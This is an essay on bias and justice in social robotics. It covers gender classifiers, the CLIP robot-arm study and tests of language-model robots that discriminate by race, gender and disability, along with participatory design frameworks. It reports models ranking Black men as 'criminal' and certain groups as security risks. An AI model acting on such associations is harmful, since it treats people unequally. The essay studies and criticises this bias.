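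In their 2023 column, Williams et al. note that people's wish to be individually recognized without carrying extra hardware may conflict with their wish for privacy, and that communities may rank the two differently. Residents of a care home might welcome a robot that recognizes their faces, while people at an immigration office might not. Researchers could compare three versions of one robot in both places: one that asks people about their identity, one that infers it, and one that treats everyone the same until their behavior suggests otherwise. They could measure mistakes, time taken and comfort, and report the results separately for each group, because an average could hide that a few people find a design humiliating when most like it.

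### Robots with no classifier to remove

Some robots have no separate gender classifier that an engineer could delete. They rely instead on a vision-language model, a general program trained to connect images with text, and any associations it has with race and gender are spread through the whole model.

Hundt and colleagues tested a simulated robot arm that used CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI. CLIP scores how closely a picture matches a phrase, which helps the arm find the object that best fits a command. In each trial the researchers placed two blocks on a table, each covered with a photograph of a different person's face, and gave a command such as "pack the doctor block in the brown box". They ran 1.3 million trials using 62 commands. For nearly all the commands the right response was to do nothing, because nobody can tell from a face whether someone is a doctor or a criminal.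 The robot did nothing in only 33 percent of trials.

The robot packed blocks with men's faces in about 50 percent of runs and blocks with women's faces in about 40 percent. When the command named a "criminal block" instead of a "person block", it chose Black men about 10 percent more often, and for "janitor block" it chose Latino men about 10 percent more often. It chose women of every group less often when the command asked for a doctor. The researchers compared each combination of race and gender with every other and found statistically significant differences in 27 of 28 pairs. With so many trials, a gap of less than one percentage point can be statistically significant, but the largest gap was nearly 12 points. These figures come from a simulation that reused the same 597 photographs, so they don't measure how often a robot would discriminate against visitors in a lobby. But they show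 that this robot treated faces unequally even though nobody had given it a field for race or gender.

Hundt also co-wrote *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, which tested language models on 16 robot tasks. The researchers put descriptions like "a blind person" or "an Iraqi person" into unfinished sentences such as "The rescue priority of [person] is" and computed the probability each model gave to each permitted ending. A robot built this way would act on the most probable ending. GPT-3.5 strongly favored nondisabled people when the robot needed help carrying a heavy box, with an average difference in probability of 0.98. It also favored them for cooking dinner, by 0.67, whatever the disability. Mistral 7B, a smaller open model, rated Black, Muslim and Jewish people, among others, as high security risks with a probability of at least 0.5. However,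 GPT-3.5 gave white people and cisgender men (men who are not trans) a low rescue priority.

Designers could avoid much of what this second study measured by keeping such descriptions out of the model's instructions, but they have less control over what users say. A user might bring up nationality, as in one of the researchers' examples, a request to take the order of "the Chinese customer". In a separate test of four chatbots from December 2023, three rated it feasible for a robot to direct people entering a secure building into one line for those permitted to enter and another for criminals.

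Both studies tested models that are now old. CLIP dates from 2021 and the language models in the sentence-completion tests date from 2022 and 2023, so the results don't show how often a robot running a 2026 model would discriminate. OpenAI has also withdrawn the GPT-3.5 version, so nobody can repeat that half of the work. A more lasting problem for Williams is that his rule assumes someone can check whether a robot represents race. An engineer can check the reception robot by looking for a race field in its database, but the practical way to check a robot built on a vision-language model is to see whether its behavior changes with the race of the person in front of it.

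His argument allows two replies. He could recommend keeping such models out of robots that deal with people, and the 2023 column already advises against using large language models to produce robot speech. He could also recommend limiting what the model receives. A robot could use a simple detector to find people and blur them in the image before sending it to the model, which would still see enough of the room for many cleaning or delivery jobs. Blurring wouldn't help a robot that has to hand someone a cup, or one that hears voices. A convincing test would put current models in working robots, with volunteers who had stated their own race and gender, and compare how the robots treated them with and without the blurring. If blurring removed the differences in treatment, designers could follow much of Williams's advice without giving up these models. If the differences persisted, he would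 have a stronger case for keeping the models away from people.

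## What Williams would have roboticists do instead

Williams's most specific advice is about robot speech. In their 2023 column, Williams et al. recommended that robotics researchers avoid using large language models to generate it. They reasoned that these models often write fluently but inaccurately or inappropriately, which would make a robot more likely to repeat gender stereotypes, reveal private information or weaken people's moral norms.

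The advice covers only what the robot says. A reception robot could still use a language model to work out that "Where do I go for the ten o'clock?" is a request for directions, and then answer with a sentence an engineer wrote. The engineer could check every sentence for "sir", "madam" and gendered pronouns before the robot went into the lobby, which is impossible when a model composes a new answer each time.

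Much of robotics has done the opposite. In March 2025, Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics, a version of its Gemini model that controls robots and responds to everyday language. Williams has accepted a limited use for such models. In *Scarecrows in Oz*, a 2024 position paper, he and three co-authors wrote that putting them directly on interactive robots may be unsuitable for reasons of ethics, safety and control, but that researchers could still use them as stand-ins for parts of a robot's software that don't exist yet. This relaxes the 2023 advice for laboratory prototypes but not for robots used in public.

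The column's point about accuracy is weaker now, because language models make far fewer mistakes than they did in 2023. The worry about influence may be stronger, since people have more reason to trust a robot that is usually right, even when it is guessing someone's gender. A complete ban is therefore harder to defend now, but prewritten sentences are still safer for a robot that only needs to say a few dozen things.

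### Weighing what a sentence gives away

Williams et al. also want robots to consider what listeners might infer from a sentence before saying it. If someone asks the reception robot whether Sam has arrived, "She's on the fourth floor" answers the question but also assigns Sam a gender. If the only office on that floor is a counseling service, the answer reveals something about Sam's health too. A robot that followed this advice would work out both inferences and say "Sam has signed in" instead.

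Someone has to tell the robot what is on the fourth floor and why that is sensitive, but no programmer can anticipate every such fact. It would help if the robot recorded where its information came from. Williams et al. warn that robots that don't do this pose an outsized risk to privacy. If the robot had recorded that it overheard Sam mention an appointment, it could treat the appointment as private without knowing what it was for.

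They would also have designers make a robot's real abilities obvious and have the robot tell people how certain it is. Users should know what data the robot collects, who can see it and how to remove it. One suggestion is "privacy knobs", settings that control what the robot stores and repeats.

They think not every robot needs to make small talk. They advise limiting robots to topics where designers can guarantee responsible communication, and having robots profess ignorance about other topics. Taken literally, "guarantee" would rule out almost all open conversation. The advice also conflicts with their hope that robots will respond carefully to sexism. If a visitor says that a woman shouldn't be running the company, and the robot replies that it can only give directions, bystanders may take the reply as approval. Designers could write one firm reply for such remarks, but the robot would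 need to recognize them reliably.

Williams et al. ask roboticists to reconsider where they deploy talking robots and whether to keep them out of privacy-sensitive settings altogether.

### Revising, rethinking and ripping up

According to Williams's outline, the book's perception chapter ends with three levels of change, from small to large: "revising", "rethinking" and "ripping up". The chapters on appearance, moral reasoning and policing end the same way. He explained the levels to AI for All Tomorrows in general terms, without applying them to perception. Revising keeps the current approach and tries to avoid its worst results. Rethinking questions some of its default assumptions. Ripping up means returning to the history of the technology and asking what people might have built if they had started from different assumptions.

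For the reception robot, revising could mean adding a third gender value and raising the classifier's threshold. Rethinking could mean removing the classifier and letting visitors enter how they want to be addressed. Ripping up could mean asking why anyone wants a machine to watch the building's door, and perhaps hiring a receptionist. Williams's objections rule out revising as a lasting solution, because the robot would still infer visitors' gender from camera images.

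On the podcast, he gave an example of history taking a different course. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, the source of the word "robot", depicted robots as workers. In Williams's account, the American company Westinghouse then showed a robot made to look like a Black sharecropper and invited people to shoot an apple off its head. Engineers in Japan disliked the future the play depicted and built a robot for social interaction instead of labor.

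Williams doesn't think any one level solves everything. For example, he said that designing more robots to look like people of color sounds inclusive but would put those figures in servants' roles. Some designers have had robots speak African American Vernacular English as an anti-racist method. When a technology company did the same with a voice assistant in 2025, some people online saw it as a digital form of blackface. He concluded that such a design depends partly on who makes it and why, so roboticists also have to consider whom they hire and whether a robot is the right solution.

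### The reception robot under Robots for Social Justice

Robots for Social Justice, the 2024 framework by Zhu and colleagues, starts before anyone has decided what a robot should perceive. It makes five recommendations about what researchers should specify. The table applies them to a version of the reception robot for deaf visitors.

| What researchers should specify | A possible answer for the reception robot |
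|---|---|
| The community that should benefit | Deaf visitors, who may be unable to use a spoken reception service |
| The human capability to enhance | Affiliation, which includes being treated with dignity and without discrimination |
| Evidence from listening that the community values this | Interviews about whether deaf visitors want a robot, a screen or a receptionist who signs |
| The structural conditions behind the need | Employers that don't pay for sign language interpreters |
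| Who holds power | The building's owner chooses the robot, its maker controls the software, and visitors control neither |

The capability is one of ten that the philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists as things people need to be able to do or be. Her list also includes being able to seek employment, so a human receptionist whose job is at risk could answer very differently from a deaf visitor. The interviews might also show that deaf visitors would prefer a screen, and then the researchers would have no reason to build the robot.

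Nothing in the table requires a gender field. A designer who wanted one would have to name the people it helps and show that they want it, which is harder than showing that a classifier is accurate.

Few researchers had met a similar test. Zhu and colleagues examined 521 papers from the main HRI conference between 2012 and 2022. In 90 of them, researchers clearly considered the needs of a specific group of users, and in 79 of those they sought to enhance at least one of Nussbaum's capabilities. Communities of color and low-income communities were not among the groups researchers most often served. One author made all the classifications, so another reader might have counted somewhat differently. The team acknowledged that all of its own work would fail at least one of the criteria.

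### Asking trans and non-binary people about a they/them robot

A non-binary student in Williams's laboratory showed trans and non-binary people a design for an explicitly agender robot and interviewed them about it. Because people readily assign machines a gender, the laboratory had given the robot this identity instead of trying to remove every sign of gender. Its body and voice had no clear gender, and it said it used they/them pronouns.

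Williams told AI for All Tomorrows that the participants were excited by the robot and saw it as an agender character. They thought it could challenge stereotypes and introduce people to non-binary identities. They also worried about "rainbow capitalism", in which a company uses LGBT identities to sell products. They said that if all robots were like this one, people might meet agender robots more often than agender humans, which could dehumanize real people. Participants who raised this concern wanted the robot to be one design among many.

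A single laboratory can't meet that condition, because it depends on what other companies build. The interviews were also about the gender a robot presents, so they don't show whether the participants would want a robot to record their own gender.

### What the power analysis adds

The fifth recommendation in Robots for Social Justice is to map who has power over whom. Williams's Matrix-Guided Technology Power Analysis sorts that power into the four domains of Collins's matrix. It also covers the history behind a technology's default path and the alternatives to that path.

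A robot that Williams described to AI for All Tomorrows shows why the sorting could be useful. It taught English in South Korean classrooms with a white woman's face on its screen. The children were told it was autonomous, but teachers in the Philippines, most of them women, were operating it remotely, and software transferred their expressions to the white face. A researcher interested only in interpersonal power might ask how well the robot held the children's attention. One who considered cultural power would also ask why an English teacher should look white, and considering structural power would bring in the hidden workers and the history of American imperialism in both countries.

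The method helps designers notice such problems, but it doesn't rank them. The four domains alone wouldn't determine whether it is better for a company to make the teachers visible but pay them badly, or to pay them well but keep the white face.

In their 2026 paper on teaching robotics, Zhu and colleagues combined the power analysis with three other frameworks. The creators of all four held workshops and produced eleven principles and eight strategies for teaching. Agreement among the frameworks' own creators is weak evidence that students taught this way would design better robots, and the team has left classroom trials for later. Williams also hopes students will read his book in technology ethics classes, and he announced in *Update 12* that the digital edition was free.

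Williams's broadest proposal is an abolitionist robotics, which he introduces in the chapter on policing in *Degrees of Freedom* (2025). Abolitionists want to replace institutions such as police forces and prisons instead of reforming them, and Williams connects robot design with their movements. He had earlier helped launch "No Justice, No Robots", a campaign that asked roboticists to agree not to work with the police.

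### Who should benefit first?

Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026), in *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, compared the Robots for Social Justice framework with six conceptions of justice from Western philosophy, asking who should receive goods, which goods, and on what basis. They found that the framework has most to offer on the first question, because it directs engineers to specific communities. It is less clear about which goods those communities should receive and does not specify the basis for distributing them, although "equitable distribution" is central to its definition of good engineering.

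The omission matters when designers have to choose. Suppose the reception robot's maker can afford only one improvement. Translation would save two minutes each for 200 weekly visitors who speak little English, a total of 400 minutes. Better speech recognition would save 20 minutes each for five visitors with speech impairments, who now wait for staff, a total of 100 minutes. A utilitarian who counted only minutes would choose translation. Someone who put the greatest individual need first would choose speech recognition, and someone who trusted the market would choose whichever the building's owner would pay for. The designers could follow all five recommendations for both groups and still not know which to help first.

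Zhu and colleagues are not entirely neutral, though. They object that smartboards improved students' learning but widened class inequality, because they went disproportionately to well-resourced schools. This suggests that need should count for more than a school's ability to pay. Stating this openly would answer much of the criticism, but they would still have to explain how to weigh a severe need in five people against a milder one in 200. Williams's case against gender classifiers depends much less on this question, since it concerns what a classifier does to people rather than who gets the robot.

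### When the people consulted disagree

Roboticists could ask a community to choose its own basis for distribution, but its members may disagree, and one person may want conflicting things. VentureBeat's *Researchers find conventional voice AI overlooks trans and nonbinary users* described a study of 15 people who used voice assistants. Thirteen were negative about how representative the voices were, and 11 said the assistants weren't designed for them. Yet several had mixed feelings about a system with trans representation, because they worried about privacy and doubted that developers would keep their promises.

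One way to handle disagreement is to consult people repeatedly. In *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust*, Korpan (2024) proposed that a community help write the questionnaire that measures its trust in a robot. Members would suggest what matters to them, try the robot, rate each question from "not necessary" to "essential", and repeat these steps until they had a consistent set of questions. Korpan, who also co-wrote the 2023 column, acknowledged that participatory design can exploit people or take away their agency. The process could also reach a consistent set by leaving out some people's concerns. If eight members of a group care about clear speech and two care about what the robot does with their pronouns, the final questionnaire might not mention pronouns.

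The column raises a conflict between privacy and being individually recognized without extra hardware. The conflict is harder to settle because one person's choice affects everyone else. Suppose 180 of an office's 200 employees want the robot to greet them by name, and 20 don't want it to recognize them. A robot that relies on face recognition has to analyze a face before it can tell whether that person agreed. Every morning, it would therefore scan the 20 who refused, even if it deleted the results at once.

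A vote would favor face recognition by 180 to 20, but whether the vote should decide the matter depends on one's conception of justice. In discussing gentrification, Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka distinguish a conception that gives everyone an equal voice from one that gives more voice to those with the most at stake. The second could favor the 20, for instance if some of them were trans employees whose stored photographs predated their transition. Robots for Social Justice would lead designers to ask who held power in the office, but it wouldn't give the 20 a veto.

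As an alternative, Zhu and colleagues mention building technology that communities can reprogram themselves. That could let each employee choose how the robot addresses them, but it couldn't give 180 people face recognition without scanning the other 20. Badges that the robot can read would avoid the scanning, but they would require the extra hardware people had hoped to do without. Designers might therefore learn more by asking the 180 how much they would mind wearing a badge than by asking all 200 to vote on face recognition.
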